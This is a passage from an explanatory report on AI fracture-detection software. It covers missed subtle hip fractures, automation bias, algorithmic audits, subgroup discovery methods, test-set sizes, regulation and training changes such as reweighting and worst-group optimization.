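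Delay may also increase the risk of death. Krogue and colleagues cite a study in which each ten-hour delay between admission and surgery was associated with 5% higher odds of dying within a year. If one-year mortality is 30%, near the top of the published range, this would raise it to about 31%. If the delay itself is the cause, that is about one more death for every 100 patients delayed by ten hours. But frail patients often wait longer while doctors treat their other illnesses, so their poorer health may explain some of the association.

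The harm from a missed fracture depends on the bone. A missed scaphoid fracture can fail to heal and eventually lead to wrist arthritis. Altmann-Schneider and colleagues consider a missed toddler's fracture, a fine crack in the shin bone, to be of minor importance because it is usually stable. A single sensitivity for "fractures" counts both misses equally.

### Do doctors miss more when the software is wrong?

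Software usually improves doctors' average performance. In *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support* (2024), the average sensitivity of 15 readers rose from 72% to 80% with software. Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), in *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, report typical gains of 10 to 15 percentage points for subtle and easily overlooked fractures. Even when the average improves, doctors can still do worse in the cases where the software is wrong.

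In a study by Ziegner and colleagues, three residents diagnosed 1,672 imaging studies of injured children and could revise each diagnosis after seeing RBfracture's result. They corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and abandoned a correct one in 1.5%. The average number of missed fractures per resident fell from 129 to 100.

The 1.5% includes correct diagnoses of "no fracture" that residents changed after a false alarm, so it is not the rate at which a negative answer caused a miss. The design may underestimate the danger, because the residents had to search each film and commit to an answer before they saw the software's. A doctor who sees "negative" first might search less carefully, and this experiment could not detect that.

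The scaphoid study provides indirect evidence that doctors do not simply accept a negative result from the software. Two inexperienced radiologists read the films without BoneView and, at least two weeks later, with it. Among the 51 fractures that had required CT, one reader found 35 alone and 43 with BoneView. BoneView found only 31, so the reader's 43 must have included at least 12 of the 20 fractures it missed, or 60%.

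The same calculation gives a minimum of 30% for the other reader with BoneView. With RBfracture, the minimum was 37% for one reader and 63% for the other. Some of these detections may have been guesses, because the weaker reader also reported fractures in about half of the unbroken wrists. The published totals also don't show how many of the same fractures each reader would have found without the software.

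A breast imaging experiment suggests that wrong advice can have a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms rated correctly was as follows.

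| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers do not transfer directly to fractures. Each suggestion was a category on a scale of suspicion, and a radiologist could choose the wrong category without overlooking a lesion. The researchers also made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Experience reduced the effect in this experiment but did not remove it. Comparable evidence for fractures is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics* (2026) notes that studies in the field do not always measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it.

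### Expected misses per 1,000 hip fractures

The number of subtle fractures that go undiagnosed depends on the software and on the doctor who reads the film. It can be estimated as

M = N · p · (1 − s) · (1 − c)

Here *N* is the number of hip fractures, *p* is the share that are subtle, *s* is the software's sensitivity to subtle fractures, and *c* is the share of the software's misses that a doctor catches. If 6% of 1,000 fractures are subtle, as in the Adelaide data, that makes 60 subtle fractures. The table uses sensitivities of 90%, as for the Adelaide network, and 70%, which is close to the Danish result for fractures found on CT or MRI.

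| Who reads the film | Missed if *s* = 90% | Missed if *s* = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone (*c* = 0) | 6 | 18 |
| Software and a doctor who catches half of its misses (*c* = 0.5) | 3 | 9 |
| Software and a doctor who catches one in ten (*c* = 0.1) | 5.4 | 16.2 |

The value of *c* is easy to overestimate. A doctor who finds 92% of undisplaced fractures may catch a smaller share of those the software misses, because these are likely to be the hardest ones. In the German study, the radiologists also missed both of the fractures that BoneView missed. If the radiologists' errors were unrelated to BoneView's, the chance of this would have been only about 0.5%, but two cases are too few to estimate *c*.

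Software causes the most misses when it is used as a standalone reader, because nobody is there to catch them. Christensen and colleagues report that emergency staff at their hospital increasingly have to interpret radiographs without immediate access to an experienced radiologist. If those staff rely on the software, it is in effect a standalone reader, even if nobody formally decided to use it that way.

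Software used as a second reader should reduce misses as long as the doctor does not abandon correct findings. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80% of the 60 subtle fractures and misses 12. Accepting every answer from the software instead would reduce the misses to 6 if its sensitivity for these fractures were 90%, but increase them to 18 if it were 70%. A product with excellent overall sensitivity could therefore make a good doctor worse at finding subtle fractures.

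A triage tool moves films with apparent fractures to the front of the reading queue. At a sensitivity of 70%, it would label the films of 18 of the 60 patients with subtle fractures "negative". A doctor would eventually read these films, so some of these patients would get the right diagnosis late. The delay is more dangerous for a patient who has gone home and is walking on the broken hip than for one resting in a hospital bed.

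## How can these failures be anticipated before a system is used?

A hospital that knows which fractures its software tends to miss can ask a doctor to check for them. Developers and buyers can predict some of these weaknesses from the training data and a basic knowledge of radiology. Confirming these predictions is harder because few test sets contain enough subtle or rare cases.

### Ranking the risks before testing

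For each subclass, a developer can estimate the number of training examples, the faintness of the signs, the accuracy of the labels and the harm a miss would do. The table below does this for a hip fracture tool trained on data like Adelaide's. Each estimate gets 1 to 3 points, with 3 the worst. The score is the product of the four numbers, which suits the problem better than a sum because rarity does the most harm when the signs are also faint.

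| Subclass | Training examples | Scarcity | Faintness | Label errors | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle fractures | about 290 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Fractures in bone altered by Paget's disease or deformity | unknown, probably few | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Cervical fractures | about 610 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Subtrochanteric fractures | about 220 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Severely displaced fractures | about 1,720 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

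The points are illustrative. The counts are based on the assumption that the 4,861 training fractures had the same mix as the 643 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues analysed. A fracture type gets 3 points for scarcity if it has fewer than 300 examples and 1 point if it has more than 1,000. Harm is greatest for fractures that may move apart while the patient walks on them, and lower for those a doctor would probably suspect anyway because the patient cannot stand.

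Subtrochanteric fractures are the rarest group with a known count, but they rank well below subtle fractures because their signs are usually obvious. If a tool were trained on uncorrected radiology reports, subtle fractures would deserve 3 points for label errors, which would raise their score to 81. The ranking roughly matches the Adelaide network's results, but this does not validate the method because those results influenced the choice of points.

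A hospital buying a system usually cannot count the training examples. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) recommends that developers supply a datasheet describing what the data contains and how it was collected and labelled. This would reveal underrepresented groups without sharing the images. Without a datasheet, the hospital can only assume that fractures it rarely sees were also rare in training.

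### Schema completion

In schema completion, experts define the clinically relevant subclasses in advance, label them in the test set and report the model's performance on each. The Adelaide results by location and displacement came from this method. If a professional body agreed on the definitions, hospitals could compare products directly.

The method can only find weaknesses in groups that somebody thought to list. The Adelaide list had no entry for diseased or deformed bone, so nobody noticed the network's errors on those hips until a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. A list can also go out of date, since new treatments leave new marks on radiographs.

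A longer list of categories soon leaves too few patients in each combination. Four locations and four grades of displacement make 16 combinations. Adding two sexes and four age bands makes 128, or an average of about five fractures per combination in a set of 643. But combinations matter because the categories are related. In breast imaging, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that breast density was associated with false alarms but not significantly with misses. Anyone who examined each category alone, or counted false alarms and misses together, could easily attribute errors to the wrong category.

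### The medical algorithmic audit

In an error audit, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for something they have in common. For example, a radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no chest drain. An error audit takes less labelling than schema completion and can find groups that nobody expected.

Liu and colleagues, who include Oakden-Rayner, made this review part of a five-stage procedure that they adapted from general software auditing.

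1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the software is for and what it should achieve. The hip fracture tool was meant to detect fractures in emergency patients, speed up admission and surgery, and avoid unnecessary scans.
2. **Mapping.** They trace the path from the patient's arrival to treatment and list what could go wrong at each step.
3. **Collecting material.** They gather test images, datasheets, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model. Companies seldom release a model's code, but Liu and colleagues consider it nearly as useful to be able to submit new images and see the results.
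4. **Testing.** They review errors, measure performance in subgroups and try to make the software fail.
5. **Reflection.** They decide whether the risks are acceptable and what to change.

During mapping, the auditors use failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. A failure mode is a tendency to fail under particular conditions, such as missing fractures in bone with Paget's disease. The auditors score each one for severity, likely frequency and how easily staff would detect it before it did harm. They combine the scores, usually by multiplying them, into a risk priority number.

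The hip fracture audit scored each failure's severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant that the failure could cause injury or death. An occurrence of 1 meant at most once in six months, and 4 meant several times a day. The auditors did not score detection because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures, so nearly all would have received the same score.

This scoring can understate the risk to a rare subclass. If a hospital treats 400 hip fractures a year, 24 of them subtle, and the software misses 10% of the subtle ones, it misses 2.4 a year, or slightly more than one every six months. With an occurrence score of 2 and a severity score of 4, the risk priority number is 8. A nuisance with a severity score of 2 that happened several times a day would also get 8. Liu and colleagues warn that the number is only for ranking risks, and that auditors should not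 use a cutoff to decide which risks are acceptable.

The error review can reveal a pattern only if the auditor sees enough mistakes of the same kind. The Adelaide reader study had nine subtle fractures. If the network's true sensitivity to them was 90%, the chance of two or more misses, the minimum needed to see a pattern, was only 23%. With the 38 subtle fractures in the 2020 analysis, that chance would be about 90%. Auditors can also review only the errors that the reference labels reveal.

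Liu and colleagues recommend testing subgroups defined by patient characteristics, such as age, as well as subgroups specific to the task, such as undisplaced fractures. Hospitals often have patient characteristics on record, but an expert usually has to label the task-specific subgroups. The risk ranking can help decide which ones to label first.

In adversarial testing, auditors change the input and observe the effect. DeGrave and colleagues showed that side markers and shoulder position could mislead a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest radiographs. A hip auditor could digitally fade a fracture line in steps and record when the software stopped flagging it. This would measure the effect of faintness directly, although the faded fractures might not look like real subtle ones.

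After an audit, a hospital can add human checks, restrict the software's use or withdraw it. Restricting its use works only if staff can recognize beforehand the patients whose images it is likely to misread, which is possible for known Paget's disease but not for subtle fractures.

### Searching for weak groups automatically

A computer can also look for groups of images on which a network does badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this with k-means, a standard method for sorting items into *k* clusters. They clustered one class at a time, such as all the test images labelled "pneumothorax".

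1. They ran each image through the trained network and saved the list of numbers, or features, that the network computes just before its final answer.
2. The k-means program placed *k* centres among these lists and assigned each image to the nearest centre. It then moved each centre to the average of its images and repeated both steps until the clusters settled.
3. They did this for *k* = 2, 3, 4 and 5. For each *k*, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most.
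4. From the resulting pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

A person would then compare the high-error and low-error clusters. The table gives the share of images in each cluster that belonged to a known subclass.

| Class | Subclass | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | With a chest drain | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Abnormal arm (MURA) | Degenerative disease | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
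| Abnormal arm (MURA) | Metalwork | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Carnivores (CIFAR-100) | Bears | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Clustering worked well for chest drains, because anyone comparing the two pneumothorax clusters would soon notice that most films in one had a drain and most in the other did not. It failed to reveal the network's poor detection of degenerative disease in MURA, because the disease was about equally uncommon in both clusters.

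The last column shows that both MURA clusters contained far less degenerative disease than the class as a whole. If the shares refer to the same images, most of the cases were in clusters that the procedure discarded. The network's features may therefore have separated these cases from the others to some extent, and the failure may have come from the rule for choosing clusters.

Requiring clusters to have more than 100 images would also exclude the subtle hip fractures as a cluster of their own, because there were only 38. They made up 6% of fractures, so a test set would need about 1,700 fractures to contain 100 subtle ones.

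Subtle cases are hard to cluster even when there are plenty of them. k-means tends to split images along the directions in which their features vary most. If a share *p* of the images differs from the rest by δ standard deviations on some feature, the difference adds this much to the feature's variance:

p(1 − p)δ²

Suppose that 20% of the pneumothorax films have no drain and that this shifts a feature by 4 standard deviations. The added variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 16, or 2.56. If 6% of fractures are subtle and this shifts a feature by only 1 standard deviation, the added variance is about 0.06. Differences in age, positioning or scanner could easily add more than that, and the clusters would then reflect those differences instead of subtlety.

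Displacement also varies continuously, so there may be no natural gap between subtle and mild fractures. Fractures with low scores might still form a cluster, but the cluster would mix subtle fractures with everything else the network misses. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that a network's features often suppress the irregularities that cause it to fail, so clustering can't find those failures.

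### Newer search methods

More recent methods add features from a second network. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* used a simplified version of a program called Domino. It takes features from CLIP, a general vision-language model, and combines them with the tested network's own predictions. It then sorts the images into 15 groups by finding the grouping under which the data are most probable. Each group's contribution to the probability of an image is

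P(group) × P(features | group) × P(prediction | group)^γ

A larger γ gives the prediction more influence. The researchers chose a γ of 10 for chest radiographs and 50 for skin lesions. A hospital could run the program on images without diagnoses, but it would need diagnoses to calculate each group's error rate.

To check the method, the team added two artificial marks to chest radiographs, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in diseased patients. Without information about either mark, the program found groups in which accuracy matched the true accuracy in the groups defined by the marks. Both marks were easy to see, so the test does not show that the program could find a group defined by a faint sign.

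On real skin images, the program found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions in which the classifier was right only 5% of the time. The classifier must have wrongly flagged at least 680 of the benign lesions, so its errors in this group were mainly false alarms rather than missed cancers.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a similar method on a network that detects an enlarged heart. The network's sensitivity was 0.47 across 22,281 chest radiographs. Sensitivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by recorded characteristics, such as age, race and X-ray view, but from 0.10 to 0.98 across the 15 groups that the method found.

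The wider range partly results from the method. The program groups images by the network's predictions as well as their features, so it tends to put high-scoring images together. In such a group, the network flags almost every image, which produces high sensitivity and low specificity whatever else the images have in common. In the most extreme group, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity 0.02, and the only shared trait Bissoto and colleagues could identify was a high score. The group's AUC was low (0.67), but grouping images with similar scores can lower the AUC too.

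Other groups may be more informative, but the team could not always explain them. One had a sensitivity of only 0.22, and no recorded characteristic distinguished it. Two groups shared the description "support devices, unknown" but had sensitivities of 0.15 and 0.39. A radiologist would have to look at the films to find out why. *Beyond Metadata* also cautions that automatically discovered groups may have no clear clinical meaning.

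Another approach identifies patient groups that people can understand. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents AFISP, a program that finds the part of the data where a model does worst, then describes it with simple rules. The team, which included several US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff, used it to search the records of 60,998 hospital stays for patients whose deterioration a model predicted poorly. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall but 0.81 for patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease.

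AFISP can describe groups only by features the user supplies. In this study, those were 91 items such as diagnoses and type of admission. To find a weakness on undisplaced fractures, it would need a record of which fractures were undisplaced, so somebody would first have to label them, as in schema completion.

### How many cases a test needs

Once developers have identified a subclass, they need enough cases to measure sensitivity on it. Homeyer and colleagues recommend choosing the width of the confidence interval in advance and calculating the sample size from that. For an expected sensitivity *s* and a margin of error *E*, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

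n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / E²

With *s* = 0.90 and *E* = 0.05, *n* is 139. If 6% of fractures are subtle, a test needs about 2,300 fractures to include 139 subtle ones. If 14% of hips are broken, as in the Adelaide validation set, getting 2,300 fractures requires about 16,500 consecutive hips.

| Margin of error | Subtle fractures | All fractures | Consecutive hips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | about 580 | about 4,200 |
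| ±5 points | 139 | about 2,300 | about 16,500 |
| ±3 points | 385 | about 6,400 | about 45,800 |

The Adelaide validation set had 4,577 hips from 2,449 patients, so it was large enough only for the widest margin. A margin of five points would have required about 8,900 patients.

A network that finds every case in a small test may still miss many in use. If it finds all *n* cases, the highest miss rate still plausible at one-sided 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For nine cases this is 28%, so even if the Adelaide network had found all nine subtle fractures in the reader study, it could still have been missing more than one in four such fractures. Ruling out a miss rate of 10% takes 29 cases without a miss, and ruling out 5% takes 59.

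### Enriched test sets

Developers can avoid testing thousands of ordinary hips by collecting extra cases of a subclass, such as subtle fractures. Adding more fractures of every kind is not enough. When the Adelaide reader study did so, only nine of its 200 fractures were subtle.

To collect 139 subtle fractures, a radiologist might have to grade about 2,300 fractures from the hospital's archive. At one minute each, that would take about 39 hours, plus time to confirm doubtful cases.

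The overall results from an enriched set do not apply to ordinary patients. Suppose a set contains 139 subtle fractures and 139 others, and the software's sensitivity is 0.90 for the first group and 0.99 for the second. The average is 0.945. Weighting each sensitivity by its usual share gives the figure for a typical clinic:

0.06 × 0.90 + 0.94 × 0.99 ≈ 0.985

Weighting cannot correct for how developers found the cases. If they search for fractures confirmed by CT, they will find only patients whose doctor was suspicious enough to order a scan. If the subtle fractures come from one hospital and the others from another, a difference in scanners could be mistaken for an effect of subtlety. Homeyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a subset does not differ from the rest in unintended ways. They also advise against replacing real test images with synthetic ones, which rely on simplified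 models of how real images vary.

### Can the software warn about its own mistakes?

Software could compensate for a known weakness by warning doctors when a result is unreliable. One type of warning uses the score *p*. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the score *p* is 0.5. A fracture with a score of 0.26 has an entropy of 0.83, so a warning would probably appear. A fracture with a score of 0.02 has an entropy of 0.14, so the network has missed it with apparent confidence. Rare fractures that look like common unbroken hips tend to get such low scores.

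In the Adelaide data, about two of the subtle fractures scored lower than a typical unbroken hip. A score-based warning that flagged these fractures would also flag more than half of all unbroken hips.

Commercial products already give a warning of this kind when they classify a film as "doubtful". In the German hip study, BoneView gave this warning for six of the eight fractures it did not mark as positive. In the Danish study, SmartUrgences gave it for only one of the four scan-detected fractures it did not mark as positive. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that warnings help least with the faintest fractures.

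Developers can also train several networks and warn the doctor when their predictions differ. This will not help if all the networks learned from the same labels and missed the same faint sign, because they will then give the same wrong answer.

Another type of warning detects unusual images by measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. It might well flag severe deformity or an unfamiliar implant. But a hip with a subtle fracture looks much like an unbroken hip, and the training set contains tens of thousands of those. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that these detectors find stark outliers but have difficulty with subtle variations in how an image was taken, even when those variations make the network less accurate. The same difficulty is likely to apply to faint fractures, though this is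 not direct evidence about them.

Saliency maps are not a reliable warning either. In a paper included in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam point out that even untrained networks can produce maps that look reassuring. They recommend using the maps to look for patterns across many cases, not to judge a single diagnosis.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines require

Section 892.2090 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires software that detects findings such as fractures on radiology images to be tested on cases that represent typical patients. Developers may enrich the test set only to include enough cases from important subsets to estimate performance, with a confidence interval, for each. The rule gives examples of these subsets, including ones defined by other diseases and by how the image was taken, but does not list types of fracture or set a minimum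 number of cases.

The FDA has similar requirements for software that analyses tissue slides. According to Homeyer and colleagues, test sets must cover the whole range of challenging cases and allow separate results for relevant subsets. The product's labelling must also disclose limitations, such as too few cases of a certain type. Homeyer and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the US rules were much more specific than the European ones, but that neither explained how to meet the requirements or check compliance.

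The EU has since adopted its AI Act, which classes most diagnostic software as high-risk. Test data must be sufficiently representative and have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people the system is intended for. An earlier draft required data to be "free of errors and complete", but the final text requires this only as far as possible. These requirements will not apply to medical devices until 2027 at the earliest. Like the US rule, the Act sets no sample size, and its wording about groups of people does not clearly cover types of fracture.

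Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should publish but do not control which products reach the market. Bissoto and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI, which covers prediction models, stresses detailed subgroup analysis, while FUTURE-AI and PROBAST+AI call for systematic assessment of bias. For clinical trials, Liu and colleagues report that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI make an analysis of errors a minimum requirement.

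Public information about products still falls well short of this. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices, which found that patients' race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of devices and information on age subgroups for fewer than 19%. A buyer concerned about undisplaced fractures will therefore probably have to ask the vendor how many were in the test set and how many the software missed.

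## Can training be changed to reduce these misses?

Developers can change the training cases, the images or the penalty for errors to reduce misses in a weak subclass, but each change addresses only some causes. If developers have shrunk the radiographs until the fracture line is gone, repeating subtle fractures more often during training won't help. Sharper images can keep the line visible, but they won't help much if the training set has only a handful of these fractures.

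### Giving rare cases more influence

The most direct way to address rarity is to collect more cases. With Adelaide's mix of fractures, doubling the estimated 290 subtle ones would require another 4,861 fractures of all types, so a selective search is more practical. Akbarian and colleagues used their partly trained network to choose new films, favouring those with high or uncertain fracture scores. This finds borderline cases quickly but tends to miss fractures that the network scores as clearly normal.

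Oversampling shows the network the existing rare cases more often. *Diagnosis by Composition* (2026), a paper on liver lesions in CT, describes a moderate version that draws each disease in proportion to the square root of its number of scans. In the Adelaide data, this would raise subtle fractures from 6% to 20% of the fractures drawn, and each subtle fracture would appear about four times as often as any other fracture. Raising them to half would require showing each one 16 times as often as any other, which makes it easier for the network to memorize those films.

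Reweighting multiplies the penalty for errors on the rare cases and has much the same effect. Suppose again that *a* fractures and *b* unbroken hips look identical to the network. If each fracture has weight *w*, the best score for all of them is

p = wa / (wa + b)

With 100 fractured hips and 290 unbroken ones, raising *w* from 1 to 3 raises the score from 0.26 to 0.51. At a cutoff of 0.5, the network then catches all 100 fractures but also flags all 290 unbroken hips. Lowering the old network's cutoff to 0.25 would have had the same result.

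Reweighting helps more than lowering the cutoff only if the images differ in a way the network has not yet learned. In the earlier example of gradient starvation, a weight of 3 would raise the subtle fractures' push towards learning the faint line from 145 to 435. But reweighting cannot restore a line that disappeared when developers shrank the image. Developers also need to know which training fractures are subtle before they can oversample or reweight them.

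### Synthetic images

Generated images could supply more rare cases, but a generator that learns from the same few examples may only produce variations on them. In *Flow Matching with Optimized Subclass Priors for Medical Image Augmentation*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) tried to preserve variety by dividing some diagnoses into groups of similar images and generating new images for each group. On one chest radiograph collection, balanced accuracy (the average sensitivity across all diagnoses) was 0.157 with real images alone, 0.149 with ordinary synthetic images added and 0.162 with their method.

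The gain of 0.005 is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs on real images alone (0.014), but the method also had the highest average on a second radiograph collection and on CT slices, so it may help a little. It may not separate the rarest subclasses, because the smallest group it formed when splitting a diagnosis had 95 images.

Early arthritis gives a similar result. In *Comparing Real and ChatGPT-Generated Radiographs for Training Deep Learning Models*, networks trained only on generated knee films did poorly on real ones. Adding generated films to real ones modestly improved the AUC, but the increase in sensitivity for grade 1 was not statistically significant. Realistic images are not necessarily useful for training. In *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants*, radiologists had trouble telling real films of a rare infant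 fracture from synthetic ones, but the study did not test whether the synthetic films improved detection.

Developers can also build new images from real anatomy. *Enhancing fracture diagnosis in pelvic X-rays by deep convolutional neural network* describes rotating CT scans and projecting them onto a plane, so that one patient yields many radiographs. These show existing fractures from new angles but don't add new fractures to the training data. *Scaphoid Fracture Detection and Localization Using Denoising Diffusion Models* describes drawing random fractures on scaphoid radiographs, with a mask marking the location of each. This method can produce any number of faint fractures, but the network will learn what a real fracture looks like only if the drawn lines resemble real ones.

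### Making faint signs easier to learn

Higher resolution preserves thin lines, and cropping does so without making the input larger. *A Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Method for Accurate Detection of Early Nondisplaced Fractures* (Hsieh, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that crops the image to the femoral neck and then searches it for undisplaced fractures.

Cropping can fail if the network doesn't locate the joint correctly. Yang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Garden classification of femoral neck fracture using deep-learning algorithm*, trained one network to locate the hip and another to classify the fracture. At their own hospital, the first network failed to locate the joint properly in 24 of 1,588 side views, but the crop left out the fracture in only seven. At a second hospital, it located only 84% of the hips in side views.

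Yang and colleagues also tested whether adding the side view helped 12 different networks distinguish undisplaced from displaced fractures. The AUC rose slightly for all 12, but at the chosen cutoff, sensitivity to undisplaced fractures rose for six, fell for five and stayed the same for one. Every patient had a fracture, so the study could not test whether the side view helps a network find fractures it would otherwise miss.

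CT and MRI can correct the labels of fractures that doctors missed on radiographs and show where each fracture is. In *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning for evaluation of C-spine injury*, a radiologist used CT reports to draw boxes around neck fractures on radiographs, including fractures that were not clearly visible there. A box marks where the network should look for a faint sign. If the radiograph contains no sign, the network can only memorize the image or learn that fractures are common in that location.

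Yoon and colleagues used follow-up imaging to identify 139 films of occult scaphoid fractures. They used most of these films, oversampled, to train a second network, which rechecks films that the first has classified as normal. The first network found 11 of the 22 occult fractures in the test set, and the second found nine more. But false alarms rose from 108 to 469 among 1,379 films of unbroken bones. They did not report how many occult fractures the first network would have found if its cutoff had been lowered to produce the same number of false alarms, so the benefit of the extra training is unclear.

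### Training on finer labels

Labeling subtle and displaced fractures separately could help with both rarity and faintness. The network then has to learn what an undisplaced fracture looks like, because recognizing only displaced ones doesn't reduce its training penalty as much. To get a yes-or-no answer, developers can add the probabilities of all the fracture types, if the types do not overlap.

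Akbarian and colleagues trained their network on 213 hip categories, many from the AO-OTA system that surgeons use to describe fractures. They report that the detailed categories improved learning, contrary to their expectations. But they published no comparison with a network trained on broad labels, so readers cannot tell how large the benefit was or whether it extended to subtle fractures. They also shrank whole films to 256 pixels, which may have erased some details that distinguish the categories.

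Fine-grained labels can also be unreliable. The two surgeons who labelled the test films agreed almost perfectly on whether a hip was broken (kappa 0.93), but kappa was only 0.59 for one common group of fractures and below 0.30 for several smaller categories. Some categories had fewer than 100 training films.

A network trained on broad labels may already represent some of the finer distinctions within them. *DDxBasis* (2026) tested this with hairy cells, the abnormal white blood cells of a rare leukaemia. When the training labels grouped these cells with ordinary lymphocytes, a single measure taken from the network's features still separated the two with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.86 when they were labelled separately.

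### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average penalty, Σ *p*_g *L*_g(*f*), where *p*_g is group *g*'s share of the training data and *L*_g(*f*) is model *f*'s average penalty on that group. Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), replaces the average with the largest group penalty:

minimize over f: max over g of L_g(f)

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains this as training for the least favourable mix of patients. The penalty for any mix is a weighted average of the group penalties, so it is highest when every patient comes from the group with the highest penalty.

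Suppose one model has an average penalty of 0.05 on obvious fractures and 0.70 on subtle ones, while another has 0.10 and 0.40. If 6% of fractures are subtle, the overall averages are 0.089 and 0.118. Ordinary training minimizes the overall average, so it favors the first model. Worst-group training minimizes the highest group average, so it favors the second, whose highest is 0.40 rather than 0.70. A real system would also include unbroken hips as a group, so that a network that labeled every hip as fractured would incur a high penalty.

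In practice, the program gives each group a weight *q*_g and updates it during training:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η L_g) / Σ q_h · exp(η L_h)

The sum covers all the groups *h*, and η sets how quickly the weights change. Groups with a high penalty gain weight, so training focuses on them until another group has the highest penalty.

Weighting groups during training can be unstable when a group is very small. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a collection with only five training scans of women with squamous cell lung cancer. The paper's method adds a term that keeps the weights more even, because on small datasets nearly all the weight can otherwise shift to a single hard group.

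Worst-group training may also cause false alarms if some fractures in a group are invisible on the film. The network can reduce its penalty for missing these fractures on new films only by also raising the scores of similar unbroken hips. The training may keep pushing it to do so, even though it learns no useful sign.

### GEORGE: worst-group training without subclass labels

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), proposed a method called GEORGE for datasets whose subclasses nobody has labelled.

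1. Train a network on the broad labels, such as "fracture" and "no fracture".
2. Save the network's features for every training image, as in the k-means search, and compress them into fewer numbers.
3. Cluster the images within each class. The program chooses the number of clusters automatically and searches for small clusters inside large ones, because standard methods often missed small groups.
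4. Treat each cluster as a group, even if nobody knows what its images have in common.
5. Train a new network to minimize the penalty on the worst group.

The table gives the original results for the worst subclass or, in the skin data, for lesions that needed a biopsy. The last column shows the results of worst-group training with the true subclass labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True subclass labels |
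|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, some on unusual backgrounds (accuracy) | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Faces, with few blond men (accuracy) | 41.1% | 52.4% | 85.9% |
| Handwritten digits, with few 8s (accuracy) | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy (AUC) | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.876 |

The gains were large for birds and faces but tiny for skin lesions, the only medical dataset, where the difference of 0.009 was within the variation between runs. The overall AUC for skin lesions fell from 0.956 to 0.935. Some of this loss may be harmless, because coloured patches appear in 48% of the benign images and make them easy to classify. A network that relied less on the patches would misclassify some of them.

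The clusters explain part of the gap between GEORGE and training with true labels. One cluster contained 95% of the water birds photographed on land, but these made up only 15% of the cluster's images. Most of the extra weight therefore went to birds that the network could already classify.

Sohoni and colleagues point out that clustering cannot separate two subclasses with identical features, but the network must also perform equally well on both. A large difference in performance therefore implies that their features differ. Subtle hip fractures are a harder case for clustering because the network scored about 90% of them above the cutoff, like other fractures.

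### Recent comparisons on medical images

Newer studies suggest that changing the penalty helps less reliably than the early results for birds and faces implied. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, carefully tuned ordinary training before comparing it with other methods. The table gives their AUCs for detecting malignant lesions in two skin image collections. The "worst group" is the age or skin-tone group with the lowest AUC.

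| Method | HAM10000, all | Worst age group | Fitzpatrick17k, all | Worst skin-tone group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| Oversampling or undersampling groups | 0.878 | 0.848 | 0.908 | 0.890 |
| Worst-group training | 0.877 | 0.840 | 0.907 | 0.901 |
| Random changes to training images | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.913 | 0.902 |
| CLIP, without training on the task | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.699 | 0.698 |

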